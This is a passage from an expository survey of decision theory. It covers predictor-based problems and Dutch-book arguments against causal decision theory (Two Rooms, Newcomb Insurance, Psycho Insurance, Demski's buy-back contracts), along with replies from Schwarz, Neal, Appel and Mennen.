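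- If CDT is true, an agent who embodies CDT strictly prefers Room 2 to Room 1.
- An agent who embodies CDT strictly prefers Room 1 to Room 2.

Together they imply that CDT is false. The first premise applies the Guaranteed Principle. If CDT is the correct theory of rational choice, an agent who embodies it is perfectly rational and knows she will choose well in Room 2, so the principle applies to her. The second premise comes from the calculations above. Like Oesterheld and Conitzer, Spencer locates the mistake in the later choice. The agent is right to prefer Room 1, given that she would take a box in Room 2.

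### Can a causal theorist reject the first premise?

A defender of CDT could say that the agent is protecting herself from a bad choice, as the man with the lesion would be. But CDT recommends the choice she is avoiding. If CDT is correct, the choice isn't bad, and she needs no more protection than any other rational agent.

The idea that extra options never make a decision worse might be a better target, because a predictor can respond when an agent has more control. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a betting problem in which some followers of CDT do better if they can't settle two choices at once. With control over both, they would choose differently, and the predictor would foresee this and be less likely to put money in a box. In Two Rooms, however, the envelope contains $40 whatever the Frustrater predicted, and the agent knows this before she chooses a room.

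Spencer acknowledges that the Guaranteed Principle resembles causal dominance, so one-boxers who reject dominance reasoning may reject his principle too. Causal theorists accept dominance reasoning, so they can't reject the principle on that ground.

### Could the agent choose a whole plan?

The second premise assumes that the agent can choose only a room. Suppose she could instead make both choices at once. She would then have four plans, which philosophers call diachronic options: take the $35, enter Room 2 and take A, enter Room 2 and take B, or enter Room 2 and take the envelope. The U-values of the two box plans add up to $100, so at least one of these plans is worth $50 or more. She would therefore prefer Room 2, as the Guaranteed Principle requires.

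Spencer replies that diachronic options don't exist. Someone outside the rooms can decide which to enter and can intend to take a particular box, but she will still have to choose a box when she gets there. Philosophers disagree about whether this is right. Even if it is, it doesn't make CDT look much better, because the plan CDT recommends is to enter Room 2 and take a box. With a near-perfect predictor, the agent would satisfy the Guaranteed Principle but leave with almost nothing, having passed up both the $35 and the $40.

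Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, offers a version of CDT that evaluates present and future acts in the same way and so satisfies the principle in Two Rooms, though he shows that it doesn't do so in every case. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, thinks a causal theorist could respond to the Frustrater by adopting a risk-averse version of CDT.

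One could also defend the agent by treating her earlier and later selves as two players in a game. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma can choose rationally even though both end up worse off, and Spencer accepts this kind of explanation for some sequences of bets. He argues that it fails for Two Rooms. Suppose both selves think that A and B are equally likely to contain the $100. Both would then rank the plans by U-value in the same order: $50 for entering and taking either box, $40 for entering and taking the envelope, and $35 for Room 1. They agree that every plan involving Room 2 is better than Room 1, so a conflict between them can't explain why the earlier self chooses Room 1.

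### Does another formula for CDT help?

Some causal theorists calculate U-values by a method called imaging. To evaluate an act, the agent shifts her credence from each possible world where she doesn't perform it to the most similar worlds where she does. In Two Rooms, this raises the question of how to divide the credence that moves to Room 2 between worlds where she takes A and worlds where she takes B.

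On David Lewis's view, the agent divides the credence according to her existing credences about what she would take, given where the money is. If the money is in B, she probably takes A, so nearly all the credence goes to worlds where she finds an empty box. Spencer's calculation then works as before.

On a rival view, she divides the moved credence equally between A and B, wherever the money is. This gives her a 50% chance of finding the $100 in the worlds that receive it. The worlds where she was already going to enter Room 2 stay as they were, and she nearly always finds nothing there. If q is her credence that she will enter Room 2 and the predictor is almost perfect, the U-value of entering is about 50 × (1 − q) dollars. Room 2 is worth about $50 when she is sure that she will stay out and almost nothing when she is sure that she will go in.

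At q = 0.3, both rooms are worth $35, so she is indifferent between them. Spencer points out that her indifference still violates the Guaranteed Principle, which requires her to strictly prefer Room 2. The rival view therefore weakens his second premise but doesn't remove the conflict.

Theories other than CDT can also have trouble with choices about whether to face a later decision. Gallow has proposed a theory that recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the Frustrater. Borchert and Spencer show in *Newcomb, Frustrated* that the theory recommends taking a box instead if the money shared between the boxes rises from $100 to $200. They then offer the agent a choice between receiving a $40 envelope outright and facing this richer Frustrater, which includes the same envelope. If she has any credence that she would take a box there, then on Gallow's theory facing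 the Frustrater can be worse news than receiving the envelope, even though she could still take the $40.

### Turning down a free $1,000

In the Opt-Out case and Two Rooms, the agent has to know that it will follow CDT later. *Frustration and Delay* removes this assumption. One of two boxes, A and B, contains $1,000,000 and the other is empty. The agent can take A now, take B now, or accept $1,000 now and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A brain scan has already predicted which box the agent will eventually take, and the million is in the other one. Accepting the $1,000 doesn't affect which box the agent will take or where the million is, and it provides no evidence about either.

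CDT recommends against taking the $1,000 and delaying the choice. The U-values of taking A now and taking B now add up to $1,000,000, so at least one of them is $500,000 or more. If the scan is 99% accurate, accepting the $1,000 has a U-value of only $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, because the agent expects to pick the empty box five minutes later. CDT turns down the $1,000 whenever the scan is more than 50.1% accurate. Deliberating for longer doesn't change the recommendation, since taking one of the boxes now has a higher U-value than delaying, whatever the agent believes about the scan.

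This seems puzzling, because accepting the $1,000 wouldn't change the agent's beliefs about the boxes. In five minutes, CDT would assign each box the same U-value as it does now, and the agent would be $1,000 richer. But the agent can't make the later choice now. Under CDT, the agent treats that choice as an event to predict, and predicts that it will probably choose badly.

The argument doesn't need the Guaranteed Principle either. It assumes only that it is irrational to refuse $1,000 when the only effect of accepting it would be to make you $1,000 richer. Causal theorists can't easily reject this assumption, because they often criticize people who leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

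## Bets placed after a predicted choice

When an agent who follows CDT chooses an act, it ignores what the act would reveal, but it uses that evidence in its next decision. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that some sequences of choices therefore guarantee such an agent a loss. In the cases below, someone predicts the agent's choice, the agent chooses, and it then gets a second offer whose value depends on the prediction.

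### Newcomb Insurance

One of these cases, Newcomb Insurance, comes from Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor predicted one-boxing and nothing if she predicted two-boxing. After choosing, but before anyone opens the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The agent knows from the start that it will have to bet.

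| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The name comes from the two middle rows, where the bet cancels out the agent's uncertainty about the box, as an insurance policy would.

If the predictor's accuracy is R, betting "right" is worth 25R − 75(1 − R) = 100R − 75 dollars in expectation, and betting "wrong" is worth the same amount with the opposite sign. The agent should therefore bet "right" if R is above 75%. CDT and EDT agree about this because the choice of boxes has already been made when the bet is offered, and both theories treat it as evidence.

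An agent who looks ahead knows that it will bet "right", so its first choice is between the first and third rows of the table. Let p be its credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing. One-boxing then has a U-value of 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75 dollars, and two-boxing has a U-value of $25. One-boxing is therefore better if p is above 0.5, and two-boxing if p is below 0.5. Leaning towards either option makes that option look better, because the agent expects to win its bet by doing what the predictor foresaw. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, leaning towards one city makes the other look better.

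Whether the agent takes one box or two, then betting "right" pays $50 less than making the other choice and betting "wrong", whatever the predictor foresaw. Neal points out that the transparent box doesn't have to be empty, since the agent still gets less in both cases if it contains any amount below $50.

An agent who doesn't look ahead has the same problem. Ahmed's "myopic" agent picks the best of the four sequences and takes its first step without asking whether it will complete the sequence. It plans to bet "wrong", but when the time comes to bet, it thinks the prediction was probably right and bets "right", so it also ends up in the first or third row.

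Nobody has taken money from the agent, who will probably leave with $125 or $25. Ahmed is criticizing the argument for two-boxing that one-boxers choose an option although they know another would have paid more. He argues that if this is a good objection to a single choice, it is an equally good objection to a sequence of choices, and that CDT recommends sequences open to it. EDT does too, since with 90% accuracy, taking one box and betting "right" has a V-value of 0.9 × $125 − 0.1 × $75 = $105, the highest of the four combinations. Ahmed accepts this, because he only needs to show that the objection gives no reason to prefer CDT.

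### Three stable states in Newcomb Insurance

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, agrees that CDT recommends a sequence of choices that does worse than another, but he denies that this is a fault. When the agent chooses its boxes, it has no direct control over its later bet. Suppose it takes one box and bets "right", which will probably pay $125. Taking two boxes and betting "wrong" would have paid $175, but both choices would have had to be different. If the agent had taken two boxes, it would still have bet "right" and left with $25. And once it has taken one box, betting "wrong" would pay $75. So neither choice was a mistake, given what the agent could control at the time.

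CDT's answer to which boxes the agent should take seems to depend on what the agent already expects. Schwarz looks for equilibria, which are states of decision or indecision that further deliberation gives the agent no reason to leave. He finds three in the first choice. The amounts below assume that the predictor is almost infallible and can foresee what even an undecided agent will end up doing.

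- If the agent has decided to one-box, it expects $125. Two-boxing would get it $25.
- If it has decided to two-box, it expects $25. One-boxing would cost it $75.
- If it is evenly undecided, it expects $75, because it will end up with $125 or $25 and each is equally likely. Either option, evaluated with even credences about the prediction, has a U-value of only $25.

The three equilibria have the same values if the predictor can foresee only *that* the agent will be undecided. Her prediction about an undecided agent is then a guess, so the agent should bet "wrong", and its average payoff is again $75.

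Schwarz calls versions of CDT that permit any equilibrium "permissive". He prefers "best-equilibrium" CDT, which requires the equilibrium with the highest expected payoff. In Newcomb Insurance, both best-equilibrium CDT and EDT recommend taking one box and betting "right".

Best-equilibrium CDT agrees with EDT here because it calculates the value of a decision at equilibrium using the credences the agent has once it has settled on that decision. For a definite choice, this value is the V-value, so the theory compares definite choices by their V-values, but considers only the stable ones. It still recommends two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is unstable because an agent who has decided to one-box still regards two-boxing as better.

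CDT's recommendation changes if the agent can choose its boxes and its bet at the same time. Taking one box and betting "right" is then unstable, because the agent can switch to two boxes and "wrong" together, which looks $50 better. No other definite plan is stable either. If the predictor can foresee how the agent's indecision will end, the only equilibrium is even indecision between the two plans that bet "right", and it is worth $75. The agent therefore expects $50 less than if it made the two choices separately.

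Schwarz admits that it seems strange for the recommendation to depend on whether we count one decision or two. He explains that the agent controls more in one case than in the other. The difference is clearest if the agent can also toss a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. An agent that could choose a whole plan should then plan to let the coin decide how many boxes to take, and then bet "wrong". But if the agent makes the choices separately, best-equilibrium CDT still recommends taking one box and betting "right".

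### Could anyone stage Newcomb Insurance?

Neal believes somebody could stage an ordinary Newcomb's problem today by sorting people into categories and predicting each person's choice from how similar people chose. He argues that this wouldn't work for Newcomb Insurance. Betting "right" makes sense only if the predictor is more than 75% accurate and participants still trust that accuracy after considering everything they know about their own deliberation.

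A participant who uses CDT to choose a whole sequence rules out the two sequences that always pay less than another, which leaves the two that bet "wrong". As he leans towards taking two boxes, he becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw two-boxing, so taking one box looks better. When he leans towards taking one box, taking two looks better again.

To work out where this would lead, Neal gives the participant a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A timer will stop at a moment the participant can't judge exactly, and the number showing then becomes his choice. He keeps pressing the button, and each number shows about half the time. His final number depends on the exact timing of his last press, which could change if he started thinking about dinner or fidgeted in an uncomfortable chair.

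His choice is therefore effectively random. Someone who predicts it from his age or education will be right only about half the time, too rarely for the bet on "right" to make sense. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts could make the predictions accurate enough.

This conclusion depends on participants trying to choose a whole sequence. An agent who works backwards from the bet avoids this difficulty, because its first choice reinforces itself. Such agents may well be predictable without a simulation. Neal grants that their reasoning appears stable but suspects that it isn't, because the outcome depends on a first impression of what the predictor foresaw, which may be based on very little thought. He also expects many participants to use the unstable method and thinks they can't be excluded from a problem meant to test CDT. This is a good reason to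 doubt that a predictor could succeed with the general public, but it doesn't help a causal theorist who accepts that we should work backwards.

If the predictor does use a simulation, Neal argues that CDT gives a sensible answer. The agent can't tell whether it is the real participant or the simulated one, so its choice may cause the prediction. Suppose it gives each possibility a credence of one half, cares about the real participant's winnings in both cases, and expects its counterpart to take one box and bet "right". Doing the same pays $125. Taking two boxes and betting "wrong" would pay $175 if the agent is real, but if it is simulated, it would cause a wrong prediction and the real participant would lose $75, for an average of $50. The other two sequences average $100 and −$25, so taking one box and betting "right" is stable, and no other sequence can have a U-value above $125. Neal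 also questions whether a simulation could be this accurate when a tiny error might change an unstable decision.

### Psycho Insurance

Ahmed's other case, Psycho Insurance, produces an actual loss. The agent can press a button or not. Pressing costs $1 if the predictor predicted that the agent would press, and pays $1 if she predicted that it wouldn't. After choosing, but before learning the outcome, the agent may bet that the prediction was right. The bet wins $0.50 if it was and loses $1.50 if it wasn't.

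| | Predictor foresaw pressing | Predictor foresaw not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

The bet is worth 0.5R − 1.5(1 − R) = 2R − 1.5 dollars, so the agent should again accept it if the accuracy is above 75%. Knowing this, the agent expects to lose $0.50 if it presses the button, whatever the predictor foresaw. If p is the agent's credence that the predictor foresaw pressing, not pressing has a U-value of 0.5(1 − p) − 1.5p = 0.5 − 2p dollars.

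Pressing has the higher U-value whenever p is above 0.5. At p = 0.7, for example, not pressing has a U-value of −$0.90, so the agent presses, accepts the bet and loses $0.50. It could have avoided this loss by doing nothing at either step. Ahmed calls the case a diachronic Dutch book. The agent loses $0.50 whether the prediction is right or wrong, whereas the buyer in the Adversarial Offer sometimes makes $2.

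The bet makes money on average for an agent who accepts it, but it also makes pressing look like the better option. Without the bet, an agent who was sure it would press would expect to lose about $1 by pressing and nothing by changing its mind. If the agent knows it will bet, it expects to lose $0.50 by pressing and $1.50 by changing its mind, because changing its mind would make the prediction wrong.

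An agent who follows EDT doesn't press the button and accepts the bet. If the prediction is 90% accurate, the agent gains 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1.50 = $0.30 on average. A seller who made these offers to everyone would lose money to such agents on average and profit only from those who pressed.

### Avoiding the sure loss

In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz again finds three equilibria in the first choice. As before, the amounts are based on the assumption that the predictor is almost infallible and can foresee how indecision will end.

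| The agent's state | Expected result | What the alternatives appear to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to press | −$0.50 | Not pressing: −$1.50 |
| Decided not to press | +$0.50 | Pressing: −$0.50 |
| Evenly undecided | $0 | Either option: −$0.50 |

The best equilibrium is not to press the button, so an agent who follows best-equilibrium CDT does not press it, accepts the bet and expects to make $0.50.

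Ahmed's argument begins with an agent whose credence that the predictor foresaw pressing is above 0.5. Schwarz replies that the credence might be that high at the start of deliberation but shouldn't be by the end. Suppose the agent starts at 0.7. If it becomes convinced that it shouldn't press, it will also become confident that it won't, and that the predictor foresaw this. Its credence that the predictor foresaw pressing should then fall to nearly 0, and it never incurs the sure loss.

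This works only if the agent compares the equilibria. At 0.7, pressing has the higher U-value, so an agent who gradually became more inclined towards whatever currently looked best would end up pressing. Permissive CDT also seems to allow pressing, since it is one of the equilibria. Schwarz considers the case a reason to prefer best-equilibrium CDT.

He also suggests that deciding to press may not be an equilibrium. An agent who is sure it will press is also confident that the predictor foresaw this. The table is based on the assumption that if the agent left the button alone, it would still bet on the prediction and lose $1.50. But perhaps it would still believe that the predictor had foreseen pressing, realise that the prediction was now wrong, and refuse the bet. It would then lose nothing, which is better than losing $0.50, so the decision to press would be unstable.

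Schwarz compares this with a two-boxer who wonders what would have happened if she had taken only the opaque box. She might answer by imagining that she took a box she already believed to be empty, or one she expected to contain a million dollars. He thinks the first answer is defensible. Suppose she enjoys discovering that she was confidently wrong and values this experience at $2,000. On the second answer, taking only the opaque box would have given her this experience, so she couldn't rationally take both boxes.

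However, accepting this suggestion also seems to remove the equilibrium that Schwarz prefers. An agent who is sure it won't press the button is confident that the predictor foresaw this. By the same reasoning, if it pressed, it would know that the prediction was wrong, collect $1 from the button and refuse the bet. This is better than the $0.50 it expects from not pressing, so not pressing would be unstable too. Schwarz's main defence of CDT therefore works better without this second defence.

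### Utility Cycle with Switching

The best-equilibrium answer doesn't help with the $60 box swap, a problem from Gallow's *Escaping the cycle* (2022). The agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay to exchange it for the next in the cycle. The table shows how the predictor fills the boxes, depending on which box she predicts the agent will end up with. A negative amount is money the agent owes.

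| Final box foreseen | Contents of A | Contents of B | Contents of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

The first two rows show why, with an infallible predictor, an agent who has taken A always finds swapping $40 better than keeping it. If it expects to keep A, the first row applies, and paying $60 for the $100 in B would gain it $40. If it expects to swap, the second row applies, and keeping A would lose it $100, whereas swapping loses only the $60 fee. So it pays $60 for an empty box, while a follower of EDT keeps its first box and breaks even.

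In Gallow's underlying choice of boxes, the predictor is 80% reliable, and her two possible mistakes are equally likely. If only A and B are available, B has a U-value $70 higher than A, whatever the agent expects to do. In a choice between B and C, C is $70 better, and in a choice between C and A, A is $70 better. The agent's preferences are therefore cyclic across the three choices, though not within any one of them, as in a money pump in the strict sense. An agent facing this less accurate predictor would still pay $60 to swap. It would still lose $60 on average, because when the predictor is wrong, the agent is as likely to find a $100 prize as a bill for $100.

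In the insurance cases, the agent's expectations determine which first choice has the higher U-value, so a causal theorist can look for better expectations. When the agent is deciding whether to swap, swapping has the higher U-value whatever it expects. If the predictor is infallible, causal dominance alone requires the swap. The agent has taken A and can end up only with A or B, so it can rule out that the predictor foresaw C, and swapping is better in both remaining cases. Causal dominance does not require a causal theorist to accept the Adversarial Offer.

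The choice of the first box doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent knows it will swap, its payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor foresaw A first | Predictor foresaw B first | Predictor foresaw C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A, swap for B | −$60 | −$160 | +$40 |
| Take B, swap for C | +$40 | −$60 | −$160 |
| Take C, swap for A | −$160 | +$40 | −$60 |

No definite choice is stable. An agent about to take A expects to lose $60 and thinks B would earn it $40, but if it decides on B, C looks better, and so on.

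Schwarz also claims that even indecision is unstable. But his table subtracts the fee from the contents of the box the agent gives up instead of the box it receives. With the amounts corrected, an evenly undecided agent expects to lose $60, and each option also has a U-value of −$60. Even indecision is therefore an equilibrium by the standard he uses in the insurance cases. Since it is the only equilibrium, the agent still expects to lose $60 there.

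Schwarz finds this case more troubling than the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, where a buyer might reasonably pay to stop himself from making a bad purchase. In this case, the three boxes are initially equally good choices, so it seems odd to pay $60 to exchange whichever one the agent took. An agent who takes B and keeps it also ends up with the same box as one who takes A and swaps it for B, but avoids the fee.

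If the agent could choose its first box and decide whether to swap at the same time, the only equilibrium would be to be equally inclined toward each of the three plans that keep the first box, and it would lose nothing. But it can't achieve this by deciding whether to swap before it takes a box. The predictor has already predicted whether it will swap, and swapping looks $40 better whichever she predicted, even before the agent knows which box it will take first.

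The loss requires a predictor who can foresee which box an undecided agent will take. If she could only guess, an agent who had taken A would think the three arrangements of the money equally likely and would have no reason to pay for a swap.

Schwarz defends CDT by arguing that the problem favours followers of EDT, much as Newcomb's problem does. The predictor leaves A empty when she foresees that a follower of EDT will take it, but puts a bill for $100 in it when she foresees that a follower of CDT will. The follower of CDT must then choose between losing $100 and losing $60, and makes the better choice.

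Gallow doesn't think causal theorists can use this defence here. He compares the loss to a tragedy of the commons, in which individually rational choices add up to a bad result. Schwarz rejects the comparison because the agent wants the same total payoff at both steps. Schwarz also concedes that followers of CDT don't, strictly speaking, have worse options when they choose their first box. Everyone begins with one empty box, one box containing $100 and one containing a bill for $100. Followers of CDT get the bill first only because the predictor has foreseen that they will pay to swap.

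## Bets priced by the gap between causal and conditional expectations

Each scheme so far depends on a particular table of payoffs. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for a general method. He argued that whenever an act's U-value differs from its V-value, a bookmaker can use the difference to take money from an agent who follows CDT, provided the agent has some chance of performing the act.

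Demski's *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018) describes a rigged game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before replying. The agent picks heads or tails and always gets 0, although the side it didn't pick would have paid 1. With experience, an agent that follows CDT comes to give each side a U-value of about 1/2. It therefore turns down a payment of 1/4 for not playing and keeps getting 0. Demski thought that nobody should be able to correct an agent's expectations so systematically. The mistake becomes a sure loss only if somebody gets the agent to bet on it.

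### The first version and the cosmic ray

In *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), Demski added two bets to Death in Damascus. Suppose again that the appointment book is 90% accurate and the man is evenly divided between the cities. When he chooses a city, he may also give up 1 unit of utility for a bet that returns 3 if he survives. Under CDT, he evaluates the bet and the choice of city together, using his unconditional credence of 0.5 that he will survive. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it.

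After he has chosen, but before he learns anything else, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He now treats his choice as evidence and gives himself a 10% chance of survival, so he accepts, expecting to gain 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2. If he survives, the two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help the causal decision theorist, because the bookmaker makes it whether or not he takes the first bet. A follower of EDT refuses the first bet, accepts the second and gains 0.2 on average.

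Alex Appel objected that this doesn't work for every gap. In his example, an agent chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. It nearly always goes left. When it goes right, it is usually because a cosmic ray has hit it and scrambled its decision, which lowers its payoff by a further 1,000. The right path therefore has a U-value of about −10 and a V-value of about −1,010.

To exploit this gap as before, the bookmaker has to get the agent to go right. He could sell it a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit by a cosmic ray. Going right with the bet is then worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which is better than going left. But the bet removes the gap by making right the best act. An agent that goes right to collect 12 has no reason to suspect a cosmic ray, so it expects to be paid and won't sell the bet back cheaply.

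Demski replied by reversing the order of the bets and making them tiny. Before the choice, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 if the agent goes right and has been hit by a cosmic ray. If one agent in a million is hit, this bet is worth two millionths. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for a tenth of a millionth. An agent going left accepts because the bet would pay nothing, and so ends up nine tenths of a millionth poorer.

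### A contract tied to one act

In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* (2019), Demski asked what a general theorem would have to assume, and in 2020 he published a revised argument based on the reversed order. Suppose the U-value and V-value of an act *a* differ. P(a) is the agent's probability of performing *a*, and X is what the agent actually gets from the original decision.

1. Before the choice, the bookmaker sells a contract that is void unless the agent performs *a*. If the agent does perform it, the contract pays U(a) − X when U(a) is greater than V(a), and X − U(a) when it is smaller. (If the amount is negative, the agent owes it.) The agent isn't choosing yet, so it treats performing *a* as evidence and expects X to average V(a). The contract is therefore worth P(a) × |U(a) − V(a)|, and the agent will buy it at any lower price. Call the price 2d.
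2. At the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for d. The sale is part of the choice, so the agent evaluates it causally. If it performs *a*, it expects X to average U(a), which makes the contract worth nothing. If it performs any other act, the contract is void. It sells in both cases.
3. The agent has paid 2d and received d. It has lost d, whatever it chose and whatever X turned out to be.

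We can apply this to Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers ordinarily lose no money. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and a man thinks there is a 1% chance that he will take only the opaque box. His credence that the box is full is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, so one-boxing has a U-value of $19,800 and a V-value of $990,000.

The bookmaker sells him a contract at a thousandth of the full size. If he one-boxes, it pays him $980.20 when the box is full, and he owes $19.80 when it is empty. Before the choice, the contract is worth 0.01 × (0.99 × $980.20 − 0.01 × $19.80) = $9.70 to him, and he buys it for $8. At the choice, he can sell it back for $4. His options then pay as follows, leaving out the $8 he has already spent.

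| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, keep the contract | $1,000,980.20 | −$19.80 |
| One box, sell it | $1,000,004 | $4 |
| Two boxes, keep the contract | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes, sell it | $1,001,004 | $1,004 |

Taking two boxes and selling pays the most in both columns, so he does that. He ends up $4 poorer than if he had taken two boxes and refused both of the bookmaker's offers.

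### What the argument assumes

In the revised version, a man who looks ahead should refuse to buy the contract. The buy-back offer is useful only to someone who holds the contract, so he can see that he will pay $8 and get back $4. A possible repair, drawn from the first version, is for the bookmaker to offer $4 at the time of the choice to anyone who will take the opposite side of the contract, whether or not they bought it. The man knows that he will accept this offer too, and beforehand he expects it to cost him $9.70 − $4 = $5.70 on average. Buying the contract for $8 replaces that expected loss with a certain loss of $4, so he buys it.

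The act must also have a positive probability. Otherwise its V-value may be undefined, since it is an expectation conditional on something the agent is certain won't happen, and nobody pays for a contract that is certain to be void. For the same reason, the possible loss shrinks with the act's probability. If the man thinks one-boxing is only 0.1% likely, the gap between its two values barely changes, but the contract is a tenth as likely to come into force. He will then pay at most about $0.98 for it, and the bookmaker can't take more from him than that.

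On the traditional view of Dutch books, any sure loss counts against an agent, however small. Demski also considers a more forgiving standard from logical induction, a theory of how reasoners with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical claims they haven't yet proved. Such reasoners will lose some money to clever bookmakers, but their total losses must stay limited. By that standard, an agent may keep a large gap between its causal and conditional expectations for an act that it will almost never perform.

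The bets must leave the best act unchanged, as Appel pointed out. Suppose the contract in the Newcomb example were a thousand times larger, with a buy-back price of $4,000. If the man's credence that the box is full rose above about 2.5%, he would do better by CDT's standards to take one box and keep the contract. This can't happen with the small contract, because one-boxing earns him at most $980.20 from the bookmaker and costs him the $1,000 in the transparent box. Demski suggests scaling bets down in this way generally, but admits that it may fail when two acts are exactly tied.

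Finally, the agent must treat its later act as independent of the purchase. One commenter noted that the price should depend on the probability of the act *given that the agent buys the contract*, which might differ from its probability before the offer. Demski agreed that he had assumed these probabilities were equal, but he thinks this is plausible for small bets and that the same assumption is usual in Dutch book arguments. For instance, people bet on elections in which they can vote, and nobody asks whether the bet will change the result. A defender of CDT could still claim that buying the contract would cause something terrible, but would need a reason to believe this.

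The bookmaker needs no private information. He has to know the act's U-value, V-value and probability, but the agent knows these too. He makes the same offers whatever the agent is going to do.

### If the agent sells only in its top choice

The most serious objection is that a follower of CDT who has worked out that two-boxing is best should be certain that he will two-box. He then assigns no positive probability to one-boxing, so there is no bet to sell him. Alex Mennen raised this objection in a critique that MIRI (2021) called thoughtful.

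The 1% may be the chance that his hand will slip. On this reading, he intends to take two boxes and sell the contract, and 99% of the time he does. Mennen denies that this is a Dutch book, because the contract had value only in the cases where he slips. If a slip leaves the agent holding the contract, and the predictor foresees slips as well as choices, he makes an average profit of −$8 + 0.99 × $4 + $9.70 = $5.66. Mennen adds that an agent who could decide in advance what to do if he slipped would keep the contract, since the U-value of one-boxing on purpose doesn't apply to one-boxing by accident.

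Demski concedes that this agent isn't Dutch-booked. He objects instead to CDT's advice, which ranks one-boxing and selling the contract above one-boxing and keeping it. A decision theory, he argues, is supposed to guide every agent, including those who sometimes make mistakes. This objection is weaker than the original one because nobody is certain to lose money.

His other reply is stronger. An agent can follow a fixed rule and still not know what the rule will recommend until it finishes calculating. Its uncertainty then doesn't come from the possibility of slips, and it really does choose whether to sell alongside whichever act it performs.

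Mennen also considers an agent that is uncertain because it expects to learn something before it chooses. Its U-values may change in the meantime, so a contract written with the old U-value may no longer look worthless when the agent chooses. If the contract uses the new one, the agent won't buy it, because the contract would have value only if the agent performed an act that looked inferior at the time.

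This doesn't protect the man in Death in Damascus. When he is evenly divided, Aleppo has a U-value of 50 and a V-value of 10, so a contract tied to Aleppo is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20. Suppose he buys it for 10 and can sell it back for 5. However his credences change, one of the cities will have a U-value of at least 50, so selling the contract and going there is worth at least 55. Keeping the contract and going to Aleppo is worth 50. He therefore sells and loses 5. The argument is strongest in unstable problems like this one, where a follower of CDT has good reason to be unsure what it will choose.

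Some critics say that the agent changes its mind for a good reason, because by the time it sells, it knows which action it is taking. Demski replies that it makes no new observation between the two offers. Even if it learned something, it would sell the contract back whatever it learned, so it should never have paid the higher price.

A causal theorist could also deny that the two expectations differ. Schwarz mentions philosophers who hold that deliberating agents should regard their acts as evidentially independent of the past. On that view even EDT recommends two-boxing, and a bookmaker would have no gap to exploit.

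### Theories with other kinds of counterfactual

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski uses "CDT" more broadly than most philosophers do, for any theory that evaluates acts by what would happen if the agent performed them, whether the connection between act and outcome is physical or logical. The contract works however the agent arrived at its expectation for the act, so the bookmaker can also sell it to a follower of FDT whose expectation differs from the V-value, provided the other assumptions hold.

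In the standard Newcomb's problem, FDT and EDT assign one-boxing the same value, so there is no gap. But in the smoking example, the gene doesn't run or model the agent's decision procedure, so a follower of FDT should evaluate smoking as a follower of CDT does. If the agent thinks it is 50% likely to smoke, its credence in cancer is 0.5, and smoking is worth 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4. The V-value of smoking is −7, so a contract tied to smoking is worth up to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the tickle defence is right, there is no gap to exploit.

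Demski's own example is a predictor who is fairly good but knows no more than the agent does about what the agent will choose. The agent already knows anything the prediction could reveal about its choice, so its act gives no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Demski concludes that timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, must either two-box here too or be vulnerable to the contract, which he calls unfortunate.

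Demski doesn't conclude that everyone should adopt EDT, partly because of a problem called *Troll Bridge*. In it, an agent gets 0 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge, but crossing gets it −10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent. An agent that evaluates crossing by what it can prove on the assumption that it crosses will decide not to cross, even if it was confident that the axioms were consistent. Demski would therefore like a theory whose counterfactual expectations match the conditional ones in real situations without being calculated from them, but he has not constructed one.

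He had also doubted whether the Dutch book was the right reason to prefer conditional expectations. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), he noted that EDT also has dynamic inconsistencies, and asked why the one that affects only CDT should decide between the two theories. He thought the argument might instead support updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses a policy without updating on what the agent later observes. He answered this doubt in 2020 by arguing that EDT is dynamically consistent as long as payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. CDT is inconsistent even in Newcomb's problem, which meets that condition.

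## How well the seller must predict, and agents whose code can be read or run

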